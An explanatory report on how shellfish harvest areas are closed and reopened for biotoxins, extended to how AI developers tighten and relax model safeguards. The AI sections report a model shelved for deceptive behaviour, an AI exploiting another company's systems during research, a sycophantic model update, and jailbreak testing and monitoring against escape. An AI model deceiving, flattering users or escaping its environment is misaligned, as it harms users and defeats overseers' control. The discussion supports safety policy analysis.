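Officials then have to decide how much of the coast to close. Oregon closes everything between the toxic site and the next clean site in each direction. A single bad result therefore stops less harvest when sampling sites are closer together, so growers benefit from having more sites. New Hampshire uses fixed boundaries, and Texas closes any waters connected to the affected area. A state can also exempt a species if it has enough data to show the species is safe.

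When a state closes a harvest area, it also has to deal with shellfish that harvesters have already taken from it. Alabama once recovered sacks of unprocessed oysters and put them back on the reef. States also have to stop illegal harvesting. FDA recommends patrols at night and on weekends and holidays, and warns that harvesters who aren't convinced a closure is needed may ignore it.

### Weaker evidence can close an area than reopen it

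A state can normally use a laboratory's results for regulatory decisions only if the laboratory passes an evaluation at least every three years. However, the state may close a harvest area using data from an unevaluated laboratory, such as one at a university. To reopen the area, it needs results from an approved method and a laboratory that meets the programme's standards.

As with the quick screening tests, the stricter standard applies to reopening, where a mistake is more dangerous. The looser standard for closures also lets officials use the fastest laboratory when toxin is rising. However, a careless laboratory's error could lead the state to close a bay by mistake, and growers would then need better evidence to reopen it than the state needed to close it. A state can limit this problem by treating results that meet only the looser standard as grounds for a precautionary closure, which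 one approved test can end.

A state cannot meet the requirement for an approved method when none exists. The programme has none for azaspiracids, and FDA lists one for the toxins that cause diarrhetic poisoning only in clams. Where there is no approved method, the guide allows the best available science. A state can use an unapproved method in an emergency if it notifies FDA and ISSC, but it must submit supporting data to keep using it. Without this exception, the first American closure for azaspiracids might never end.

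### Controlled access and lot testing

An area in controlled access is legally open, but its harvest permits carry extra conditions. The state makes an agreement with each harvester, grower or dealer, and the harvester must put a special tag on the shellfish to distinguish them from an ordinary catch.

The usual condition is lot testing, which a state can combine with screening before harvest, as in the Georges Bank protocol. FDA says a single sample is not enough to assess the risk in a new area. If the first samples contain little or no toxin, the state can reduce testing but must still test at least monthly.

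States can also test an area shortly before harvest and open it briefly. Until a state has its baseline of 36 samples, harvesting must occur within three days of sampling. At the three-day doubling time assumed earlier, shellfish that tested at 39 would reach 78 on the third day, just under the limit of 80, but shellfish that tested at 60 would reach 120. The three-day rule therefore works best with a screening level well below the limit.

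The programme developed these arrangements partly to allow harvesting in waters that would otherwise stay closed. ISSC's *Biotoxin Committee Report* (2015) supported new rules for testing each lot from closed state waters. The 2023 guide instead classifies controlled access as a form of open status, so areas with legal harvesting are not called closed.

Lot testing suits a vessel that lands a large and valuable catch, since the tests cost little by comparison. It is harder for a grower who sells a few sacks of mussels a day, because each small lot needs its own tests and the mussels lose freshness during the wait. A state can also use lot tests to clear shellfish harvested just before a closure, so the grower does not have to destroy food that may be safe.

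### Reopening criteria

The European rule comes from the European Commission's 2019 regulation. The state rules in the table are for paralytic toxins, as officials described them to ISSC in 2017.

| Authority | Results under the limit | Timing | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 in a row | At least 48 hours apart | None, and one sample can be enough in some cases |
| California | 2 | At least 3 days apart | None given |
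| Maine | 2 in a row | At least 7 days apart | None given |
| Florida | 2 in a row | At least 7 days apart | None given |
| Oregon | 2 or more | At least 7 days apart, usually 14 | None given |
| Massachusetts | 3 in a row | Over at least 14 days | Toxin falling and bloom over |
| New Hampshire | 3 | Weekly | None given |
| Alaska, except geoducks | 3 | Not specified | None given |

Washington normally uses two samples to decide whether to reopen an area, but may ask for a third if the first two don't show a decline or if toxic algae are increasing. A rule from the Washington State Legislature (1989) requires two consecutive clean samples of the same species before a recreational beach reopens. If officials can't sample a suspect beach frequently, it must stay closed until samples show that it is safe.

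Before reopening an area, all the American states also have to consider whether toxin levels in neighbouring areas are falling, and document their analysis. They only have to consider those levels, so a state could reopen a bay while toxin was still rising nearby, if it had a good explanation.

### The dispute over a national minimum

In 2015 two shellfish companies, Seattle Shellfish and Taylor Shellfish Farms, proposed a national rule for reopening harvest areas through a law firm, according to the inventory from ISSC (2015). Their proposal, ISSC's *Opening Growing Areas Closed to Biotoxins* (2015), would have required at least two consecutive clean samples taken at least three days apart. States could still have set stricter rules. The companies may have hoped that a national minimum would make it harder for a state to justify waiting two or three weeks, though this reason does not appear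 in the proposal.

The voting delegates took no action. FDA then asked ISSC to discuss minimum requirements for reopening, including how well existing practices protected people. ISSC invited officials from ten states to the 2017 workshop. The officials agreed that their programmes often differed greatly but all seemed to protect people acceptably. They concluded that states needed flexibility because their toxins, coastlines and budgets differed, and that standardised reopening criteria were "not the best approach".

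The differences between states are a reason not to impose one identical rule, but they don't rule out a minimum, which is what FDA had asked about. Alaska has a huge coast and unpredictable local blooms, while Alabama mainly has to deal with *Karenia brevis*. Under a minimum of two samples three days apart, Massachusetts could still have required three over two weeks. The evidence that every programme was safe enough was also weak, because the workshop relied on the states' own accounts and was not meant to identify deficiencies. Alaska could at least point out that no case of paralytic poisoning had ever come from its commercial harvest.

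ISSC had asked each state to explain its waiting period, and most of the answers were about past practice:

- Massachusetts cited the national guidance and said it had followed the practice since before 1988.
- Washington cited historical data.
- New Hampshire said three weeks was adequate to protect public health.
- Maine said two samples over seven days ensured that the problem had diminished.
- Oregon wanted to be sure that the trend was consistent.

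Alaska reported that, in its records, toxin in most species declines along a fairly regular curve after a bloom, so repeated samples help check that the decline is under way. None of the states gave a figure for how often its rule would reopen an area that was still toxic.

The guidance that Massachusetts followed has since become less specific. The older version, which Stryker reproduced in 2019, described at least three samples over at least 14 days as appropriate for paralytic toxins. The 2023 version says only that more than one sample is necessary, and gives two samples over seven days and three over 14 as examples of what states do.

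### The value of a second and third test

The missing figure is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the mussels in a closed bay really contain 100 micrograms per 100 grams, and results vary around that level with a standard deviation of 20. This is more than the variation between mice alone, to allow for differences between the mussels in each sample. The limit is one standard deviation below the true level, so one test reads under 80 with a probability of 0.16. If the errors in different tests are independent, the chances multiply:

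- two tests in a row: 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.025
- three tests in a row: 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.004

Requiring two clean results instead of one cuts the chance of a mistaken reopening from about one in six to one in 40, and requiring three cuts it to one in 250.

But the errors may not be independent. If the laboratory has calibrated its mice badly, both tests may read low for the same reason. If officials always sample the same sheltered corner of the bay, every sample may contain less toxin than shellfish from the rest of the bed. The next table shows the chance that every test reads under 80 when the tests share some or all of their error. In the middle column, half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from an error common to all the tests.

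| Clean tests required | No shared error | Half the variance shared | All error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 16% |

Three tests that share half their error variance give less protection than two independent tests, and repeating a test adds no protection if all the error is shared.

Extra tests also keep safe areas closed. If the true level is 60, with the same standard deviation, one test passes 84% of the time, two independent tests both pass 71% of the time, and three all pass 60% of the time. Under a three-test rule, growers in a bay well under the limit would therefore have to wait for more samples after four in ten first attempts.

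### Spacing, trends and other evidence

Spacing samples further apart can make their errors less alike. Two samples that a laboratory tests on the same morning, with the same mice and the same calibration, will probably share more of their error than two tested a week apart. A longer gap also gives a second bloom time to appear. Suppose the first clean reading is 40 and a new bloom then makes the toxin double every three days. The level would be:

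- 63 after 48 hours, the shortest gap the EU allows
- 80 after three days, as in California
- about 202 after seven days, as in Maine

A second sample taken after two days would pass, and the authority could reopen the area just as it was becoming dangerous again. A sample taken after seven days would clearly show the new bloom. The longer intervals are therefore better where blooms come in quick succession, although a European authority that kept sampling after reopening might still catch the second bloom.

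Waiting also helps because the shellfish normally get rid of toxin in the meantime. The calculation with a constant 100 micrograms leaves this out. Suppose toxin in a bay's mussels halves every week and the mouse test understates it by 60%, the worst case for the error that salt causes. Three weekly readings might look like this:

| Week | Reading | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 175 |
| 1 | 35 | 88 |
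| 2 | 18 | 44 |

An authority that reopened the bay after one clean test would be allowing the sale of mussels with more than twice the toxin limit. After two clean tests a week apart, the mussels would be slightly over the limit, and after three they would be safe, even though every reading was wrong by the same proportion. If the samples were taken only 48 hours apart, the second reading would be 57 while the true level was still 144.

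A falling trend is useful for the same reason, since an error that lowers every reading by the same percentage doesn't hide the rate of decline. Officials can use past blooms to draw a detoxification curve, which shows how fast toxin leaves a species. If toxin halves every h days, the time it takes to fall from a reading R to the limit is:

h × log₂(R ÷ 80)

A toxin level that peaks at 320 and halves every seven days takes 14 days to fall to 80. If a sample tests clean after only four days, officials should suspect the sample or the test before concluding that the bay has recovered unusually quickly.

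The EU applies this idea in its exception to the two-sample rule. An authority may reopen an area after one clean sampling if it has robust data on how toxicity changes there and recent results show a decline. The earlier readings, though over the limit, then partly replace a second clean sample. The European Commission doesn't define "robust", so the strength of this safeguard depends on the authority.

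Requiring each result to be lower than the last can be too strict once the toxin is nearly gone. If the true level stays at 15 and the readings vary only because of test error, three results will be in descending order just one time in six. Massachusetts asks for three descending results, but presumably doesn't keep a bay closed over readings of 14, 16 and 15. A better rule would require a decline only while the readings were close to the limit.

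Evidence other than toxin tests can expose errors that those tests share. A badly calibrated mouse test doesn't affect an algae count, so a high count alongside a clean toxin reading is a reason to sample again. New Hampshire, Maine and Washington use counts to help judge whether a bloom has ended. A low count is much weaker evidence for reopening, because shellfish can stay toxic after the algae have gone. Results from neighbouring areas help when a bay's own samples are unrepresentative or when currents could carry in another bloom, but they may come from the same laboratory and share its errors.

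### Species that clear slowly

Most shellfish lose paralytic toxins quickly once a bloom ends, but some clams and scallops keep them longer. Shellfish usually take two to eight weeks to clear brevetoxins, according to Stryker, but toxin has reportedly remained for nearly a year after a bloom. On the US west coast, high levels of domoic acid persisted for several months in 1991–92 and again in 2015.

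A species that gives early warning may therefore be a poor guide to reopening. Mussels are a good sentinel, but clean mussels don't show that the clams beside them have recovered. Under FDA guidance, a state that samples species separately needs to test each species that exceeded the limit before reopening.

Slow clearance also makes closely spaced samples less informative. If toxin in a clam halves every four weeks, it falls by only 5% in 48 hours, much less than the error in most tests. Two readings of 75 and 71 would satisfy the EU's normal rule without showing that the toxin was falling. Over 14 days the toxin would fall by 29%, which officials would have a reasonable chance of detecting. It would make sense to set the interval by how fast each species clears the toxin, but the rules in the table set it in days regardless of species, except for geoducks in Alaska.

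Temperature matters too, because shellfish clear contaminants by pumping water and pump less in the cold. The toxic Quebec mussels described earlier lost less than half their toxin between November and March, which implies a half-life of nearly five months. At that rate they would have needed almost two years to fall below 80, though warmer water would presumably have shortened this. An authority that relied on a fixed waiting period based on summer blooms, instead of testing, could reopen an area far too early after a winter bloom.

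### A Bayesian reopening rule

The rules so far treat a clean sample the same way regardless of what officials already know about the area. In *Integrating uncertainty into official control decisions*, Ciccarelli, Semeraro and colleagues (2026) propose a method that uses this knowledge. They designed it for shellfish contaminated with bacteria, viruses or parasites, where officials also have to decide whether to reopen an area based on a few results.

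The authority first uses past monitoring and local conditions to set a prior, a starting estimate of how often samples fail. A prior written β(4, 72), for example, works roughly as if officials had already seen 4 samples fail and 72 pass. Officials then add the new results and calculate the chance that the true failure rate is above a tolerable level, such as 10%. They reopen the area if that chance is low enough, keep it closed if it is high, and collect more samples if it is in between. The same new results can therefore lead to different decisions in areas with different histories.

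Two of the published examples show how this works, but also reveal a problem with the numbers:

- **Prior β(4, 72), 1 failure in 30 new samples:** Ciccarelli and colleagues report a 6.7% chance that the failure rate exceeds 10%, and recommend more sampling. The formula they describe gives 1.7%.
- **Prior β(10, 60), 2 failures in 30:** they report a 24% chance and recommend keeping the area closed. The formula gives 71%.

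Simple arithmetic shows the second discrepancy. The prior and the new results total 12 failures in 100, so the best estimate of the failure rate is 12%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% should be more than half. Closure is the right decision with either the original or the corrected chance. In the first example, the correction could change the decision, because the researchers support reopening in another case where they put the chance at 2%. An authority could still use the method, but it should recalculate the examples before choosing a cut-off.

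The method would also have far fewer samples to work with if it were applied to toxins. With a β(4, 72) prior, three clean results reduce the chance that the failure rate exceeds 10% only from 5.0% to 4.1%, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the prior. Publishing the prior would at least let growers and consumers challenge it, which is difficult when a state cites only "historical data". But counting samples as passes and failures discards most of the information in a toxin test, because readings of 79, 78 and 77 would count as much in favour of reopening as readings of 30, 20 and 10.

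## Tightening and relaxing safeguards on an AI model

American states write down in advance how they will reopen a closed harvest area. AI developers have published much more about when they will tighten safeguards than about when they may relax them. A model doesn't become less capable while it is restricted, so a developer can't keep testing until its capabilities fall, as a state can with toxin levels in shellfish.

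### What a threshold requires

The safeguards required at OpenAI's High level differ by field. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High result in biology or cybersecurity requires security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff probably also requires protection against the model's misbehaviour. A High result in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. A committee of OpenAI's leaders recommends the type and level of safeguards.

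Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use quick substitutes, such as blocking some answers or sending requests in one field to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It had to delete the weights if it couldn't protect them from theft, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely.

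Anthropic's current policy has no such sequence. For each threshold, it lists what the company plans to do and what the company thinks the whole industry should do. At the AI research threshold, for example, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. It recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

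### What the policies say about lifting a restriction

The 2025 policy had something close to a reopening criterion, which let Anthropic put a withdrawn model back on sale once it met the stronger deployment standard. Anthropic had to test whether realistic attackers could consistently get dangerous help from the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the standard had been met, and they had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

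Anthropic's current policy has no procedure for lifting safeguards. At the lower biological threshold, the company promises to keep its measures at least as robust as they are now, though the details may change. It must either keep to the measures it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. Outsiders can therefore find out that Anthropic has removed a safeguard, but usually only afterwards.

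OpenAI has said it may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AI News reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This condition depends on the other developer's conduct, not on OpenAI's own models. A mussel grower, by contrast, can't reopen a closed bay just because growers in the next bay are selling toxic mussels.

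People use "rollback" to mean withdrawing a model, returning to an earlier version of it, or relaxing the safeguards around it. The first two are usually precautions, and a developer can take them on weak evidence. Relaxing safeguards removes a protection, so it needs stronger evidence, just as reopening a bay to shellfish harvesting does.

### Two models held back from release

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software, an arrangement similar to controlled access to a harvest area. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to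 find them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. It added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, one of the quick substitutes in its 2025 policy. Because the release depended on these safeguards rather than on any fall in capability, it resembles scallop processing more than the reopening of a bay. Scallop processors discard the most toxic parts and sell the rest. Unlike scallop eaters, however, some users of an AI model will try to get what the safeguards block.

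In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The reported reason was deceptive behaviour (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, 2026), so OpenAI was responding to how the model behaved, not to a new capability threshold.

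The closest shellfish equivalent is a rejected lot of clams on Georges Bank, which the harvester normally has to discard but can go back and replace. OpenAI likewise released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes sections on deception and on the company's own use of the model. The new model needed its own evidence, and its release did not clear GPT-6.1.

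Replacing a failed model is reasonable, but repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by luck. Suppose a deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing. If a developer trains five such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The developer should therefore disclose how many candidates failed before one passed. It should also test each new model partly on tasks that it didn't use to correct the previous one.

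### OpenAI's research pause

OpenAI had already restricted its own research that summer, and it gave clearer conditions for resuming. One reason for the restrictions was an incident in which its AI exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then decided separately for each kind of work whether that work could safely resume, and it prioritized safety research when moving work into more secure environments.

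OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, so that it could strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' alignment. This resembles a shellfish harvest closure with reopening criteria, except that most of the conditions were about making the environments harder for the models to escape, without requiring the models to be less capable.

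The new monitoring rule also puts the burden of proof on staff. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met on 10 November. Zinner points out that the company had warned in an earlier version of its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on a forecast, not on what it had observed from current models.

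Anthropic made the declaration even though it didn't think any current model had crossed the threshold, which is like acting on an algae count before any mussel has tested over the limit. But the declaration did not itself stop any work, so it resembled an official warning more than a precautionary closure. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so the declaration may not have triggered one.

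Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more definite restriction on 30 November, a training delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security before it began training its next model in January.

The passage gives a purpose and an approximate date but no test for whether the work was finished. If the security improvements take ten weeks, "at least six" allows Anthropic to wait but doesn't require it to. More detail may come soon, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of AI development. By early December neither the training delay nor the threshold declaration had ended. The policy has no rule for deciding that the threshold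 is no longer met.

### Returning to an earlier version

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI reported that May that the update had done well in standard tests and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. The reversal took about a day.

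This was most like a product recall in which a shop replaces a bad batch with older stock. OpenAI could restore the earlier version quickly because millions of people had already used it, so its behaviour was well known. OpenAI never put the faulty update back, so it didn't have to prove that the update had become safe.

Reverting to an earlier version of a model removes a dangerous capability only if that version is below the threshold. If the developer discovers the danger late, the earlier version may be above the threshold too. Suppose skilled users work out how to get dangerous help from this month's model, and the same method works on last month's. The developer would then have to go back further or add safeguards to both.

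### Why waiting is not enough

A restricted model can become more dangerous as tools improve. If the log-odds grow by 0.05 a month, as assumed earlier, skilled users who get 50% from a model today would get 65% from it in a year.

The danger can still fall over time if other people use that time to protect against it. Project Glasswing gave organisations a chance to fix their software, and a model that can exploit a flaw does less harm once most systems have the fix. But the evidence for relaxing a restriction would then be the number of systems fixed, not the number of months passed.

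Better safeguards will probably be the most common reason for relaxation, since the developer controls them. Testers can try to get round a filter, but even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 1% per attempt, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to detect and block people who keep trying.

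Different groups of testers find different weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The company compared the system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026, which rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Its goal was for the system to match or exceed what all the outsiders had found together, and it declared the goal met in October. The comparison is useful evidence about the testing, but it doesn't show that few weaknesses are left.

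A developer could also try to remove the capability, for example by training a new version without the relevant material. The developer would need to show that the knowledge is gone and that the model hasn't merely learned to refuse or answer badly. Testers should try to train the capability back in. If a little extra training restores it, the developer has removed very little and has only added a weak safeguard.

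The last reason to relax safeguards is that the developer misjudged the model or the threshold. The model may have seen the test questions during training, or a trial may show that a model scoring 50% helps novices less than the biologists expected. Regulators relaxed the yessotoxin limit for a similar reason. But a developer that wants to sell a model has a strong interest in finding such a mistake, so someone else should check the evidence.

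### Three clean tests in the running example

A model solved 90 tasks, or 45%, on the developer's 200-task test. Skilled users could get it to score 50%, which is the capability threshold, so the developer restricts the model. The developer then retrains it to remove the dangerous knowledge and writes new tasks. If the retrained model scores 39% or less on them, the developer will lift the restriction. That score is the developer's alert threshold before any allowance for further training.

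Suppose the retraining has failed. Skilled users can still get 50%, but the model now refuses more often and the testers haven't found a way round this. The elicitation shortfall has grown from 5 points to 15. Their tests will now average 35%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The release level is this far above the average:

(0.39 − 0.35) ÷ 0.0337 = 1.19 standard errors

The dangerous model therefore has about a 0.88 probability of passing. With no shortfall, the tests would average 50% and that probability would be only about 0.001.

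The developer might copy the stricter states and require three clean tests. If each uses new tasks but the same team and methods, the probability that the model passes all three is:

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = about 0.69

Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the shortfall. Repeating it with the same tasks would help even less, because luck would affect the results in mostly the same way.

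A safe model could produce the same results. If skilled users could reach only 40% with a model and the testers fell 5 points short, its tests would also average 35%. It would also have a 0.88 probability of passing one test and a 0.69 probability of passing three. If the developer thought before testing that there was a one in five chance it had the dangerous model rather than the safe one, the chance would still be one in five after three passes.

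A second team helps if it has a smaller shortfall. The table shows how likely the dangerous model is to pass when the original team and a second team each test it once, assuming their luck is independent.

| Second team's shortfall | It passes the second team's test | It passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 10 points | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 5 points | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |

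One test by a team that falls only 5 points short is far more useful than two further tests by the original team. But the developer doesn't know how far short either team falls. It can only make a shared mistake less likely, by choosing people with different training and asking them to use different methods.

### A draft relaxation criterion

The developer could adopt the following rule before it restricts anything:

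1. It names the ground for relaxing the safeguard. Neither the time that has passed nor a rival's behaviour counts.
2. If it argues that the model is less capable, two teams must each get 39% or less on new tasks. They must use different methods, one must come from outside the company, and one must try to restore the ability with further training.
3. If it argues that better safeguards are enough, two teams must attack them separately. The developer publishes the number of attempts and successes.
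4. If it argues that the threshold was wrong, it publishes the old and new calculations, and an outside expert checks them.
5. It gives access to vetted users first and to everyone later.
6. One failed test restores the restriction immediately, and the developer must then repeat the whole procedure.

The rule would sometimes keep a safe model restricted. If skilled users could reach 40% with a model and the second team had no shortfall, the model would pass that team's test only 39% of the time. The 39% release level includes a five-point allowance for shortfall, so the developer could fairly use 44% for a team that had shown its shortfall to be close to zero. This would give teams a reason to measure their shortfall.

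Anthropic would probably object to such a rule. It stopped specifying detailed controls for future capability levels because it found lists of them "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument that a developer should make. The figures here would certainly go out of date, but a developer can update them and explain why. If it only has to make a strong argument, it can decide after the test what counts as strong.

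### Released weights

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't make people delete their copies. A shellfish recall also misses some of the food, but people eat what it misses or throw it away, while a copied model can last indefinitely.

Safeguards don't solve the problem either. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that users can probably remove them with further training, so a model with published weights might never pass the required tests of its safeguards. The developer in the running example would have to rely on the model's lack of capability, and allow for every improvement in tools that users might make later. At 0.05 a month in log-odds, keeping the model below 50% for three years would require skilled users to get no more than this on the day of release:

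1 ÷ (1 + e^1.8) = 14%

Even that doesn't account for the effect of further training. The developer should therefore treat publishing the weights as a separate decision with a much stricter limit, and never as the last step in relaxing a restriction.

### The dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training or withdraw a model whenever it couldn't provide the required safeguards. It substituted two narrower commitments to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it believes it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it will also delay to match their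 safety measures.

Anthropic gave a serious argument for the change. It said that the safeguards it had planned for the most dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. It could have kept the commitment by defining those safeguards weakly enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

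The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another company passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to act. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and the training delay in November shows that it was willing to do so.

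Critics can reply that being free to pause does not commit a company to pausing. A commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and the new conditions may seldom apply. In the passage about the training delay, Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may not often have clear evidence of a significant lead. One careless competitor is enough to release it from the other commitment. If OpenAI also adjusts its requirements to those of its rivals, each company could cite the other's behaviour as a reason to do less.

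Anthropic supports the critics on one point when it credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the filters it switched on in 2025. This suggests that a firm requirement changed what the company did. In November 2026 the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the dropped commitment among their reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company had once counted as its closest allies.

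A pause can hurt a developer's competitive position, but how much depends on how long it lasts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of the delay, so investors didn't seem to expect serious damage. A single day's share price is weak evidence, though, and investors might react differently to a year-long pause. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This argument applies more strongly to an indefinite halt than to a short delay to finish specific security work.

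Anthropic therefore had good reason to drop an unlimited promise that might have depended on safeguards it could not build, but it did not have to drop every unconditional promise to pause. It could have promised to delay training for up to three months, whatever its rivals did, if it had not finished the security measures that it was able to complete on its own. This would have limited the harm to the company while still binding it when a delay was inconvenient.

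## What testing misses and who does the testing

Shellfish controls can fail when people ignore closures or when tests can't detect a toxin that is present. Illness records show how both have happened and who noticed.

### Who still gets ill

Prakash and colleagues confirmed 187 cases of paralytic poisoning in eastern Canada between 1880 and early 1970, 24 of them fatal. Only about 1% of the known illnesses came from commercially processed shellfish, and picnickers were the most common victims. Around the Bay of Fundy, 48 of the 63 poisonings with a recorded weekday happened on a Sunday. Alaska's officials told ISSC in 2017 that personal harvests had caused many illnesses and the commercial harvest had never caused any.

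*Changing Trends in Paralytic Shellfish Poisonings Reflect Increasing Sea Surface Temperatures* (McIntyre, Miller and Kosatsky, 2021) collects 62 investigations of shellfish poisoning in British Columbia from 1941 to 2020, covering 301 cases and five deaths. In 71% of the investigations, people had eaten shellfish that they or others had gathered privately. Indigenous harvesters accounted for 24% of the investigations and all five deaths, although Indigenous people make up about 6% of the population. Many of them gather shellfish in remote places where nobody routinely tests for toxin.

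An outbreak in Oregon in May 2024 shows how quickly this can happen. The state closed part of its coast to mussel harvesting after one site reached the limit. Two days later, the poison centre reported several people with suspected poisoning from mussels they had gathered themselves. *Paralytic Shellfish Poisoning Outbreak* (Trevejo, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 cases, with seven people in hospital and no deaths. One victim's leftover mussels contained 5,500 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams, nearly 70 times the limit.

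Officials used the illness reports to extend the closure north to the Washington border, and within about a week they had closed the whole coast to mussel harvesting. Epps reports in *Paralytic shellfish poisoning on the Washington coast* that the Oregon illnesses also prompted more testing and closures in Washington, where nobody fell ill.

National figures miss many such cases. *Foodborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Marine Toxins* (Hartley, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) counts only 13 American outbreaks from shellfish toxins between 2011 and 2023, with 40 illnesses. Health departments report to the national system voluntarily, and an outbreak must involve at least two people. In British Columbia, 26 of the 62 investigations involved only one person.

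### How much credit the limits deserve

McIntyre and colleagues found only two confirmed poisoning incidents from shellfish people had bought. In 2003, six people fell ill after a shop sold mussels harvested illegally from a closed area. In 2011, toxin levels rose sharply within a week, and a grower harvested mussels before the latest test results arrived. One restaurant customer fell ill, and a recall probably prevented more cases. There may have been more than two incidents, because eight other investigations traced probable poisonings to commercial shellfish from open areas but lacked the toxin evidence needed to confirm them.

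The closures were often right. Investigators knew the status of the harvest area in 39 of the self-harvest cases, and it was closed in 26 of them. Some of those areas may have been closed because of sewage, but many of the victims would probably have stayed well if they had known about the closure and obeyed it. In the other 13 cases, the area was open. One reason open areas can still have toxic shellfish is that officials mostly test mussels, which can lose their toxin within days, while butter clams may keep it for more than two years.

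The commercial toll also stays low because companies can avoid the worst areas and canning removes much of the poison. Eating habits help too. Sea scallops were the most toxic shellfish in the Bay of Fundy over the year, but by 1971 they had caused only one recorded human illness in eastern Canada, because people seldom ate anything except the muscle, which is free of poison.

The record provides even less evidence about the exact limit. In over a third of the British Columbia investigations, the toxin level was above 1,000 micrograms per 100 grams, so a limit of 160 would have prohibited those shellfish just as a limit of 80 did. The low toll strongly supports regular testing and prompt closure, but it is poor evidence that 80 is the right limit.

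What testing misses also depends on the toxin. British Columbia had its first outbreak of diarrhetic shellfish poisoning in 2011, when 62 people fell ill after eating mussels from 15 retail locations, according to *Formation of a Volunteer Harmful Algal Bloom Network in British Columbia, Canada*. Sometimes the test works but staff see the warning too late. *Outbreak of diarrhetic shellfish poisoning associated with consumption of mussels, United Kingdom* describes six cases from 2019. The producer had sent a recall notice to a restaurant, but staff did not see it before they served the mussels that day.

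### Toxins that nobody was looking for

In 1971 Prakash and colleagues described the shellfish of Prince Edward Island as consistently poison-free. They were testing for paralytic poison, and the island had none. The mussels that caused the domoic acid poisonings of 1987 were farmed there, and at the time nobody had set a limit for that toxin or routinely tested for it.

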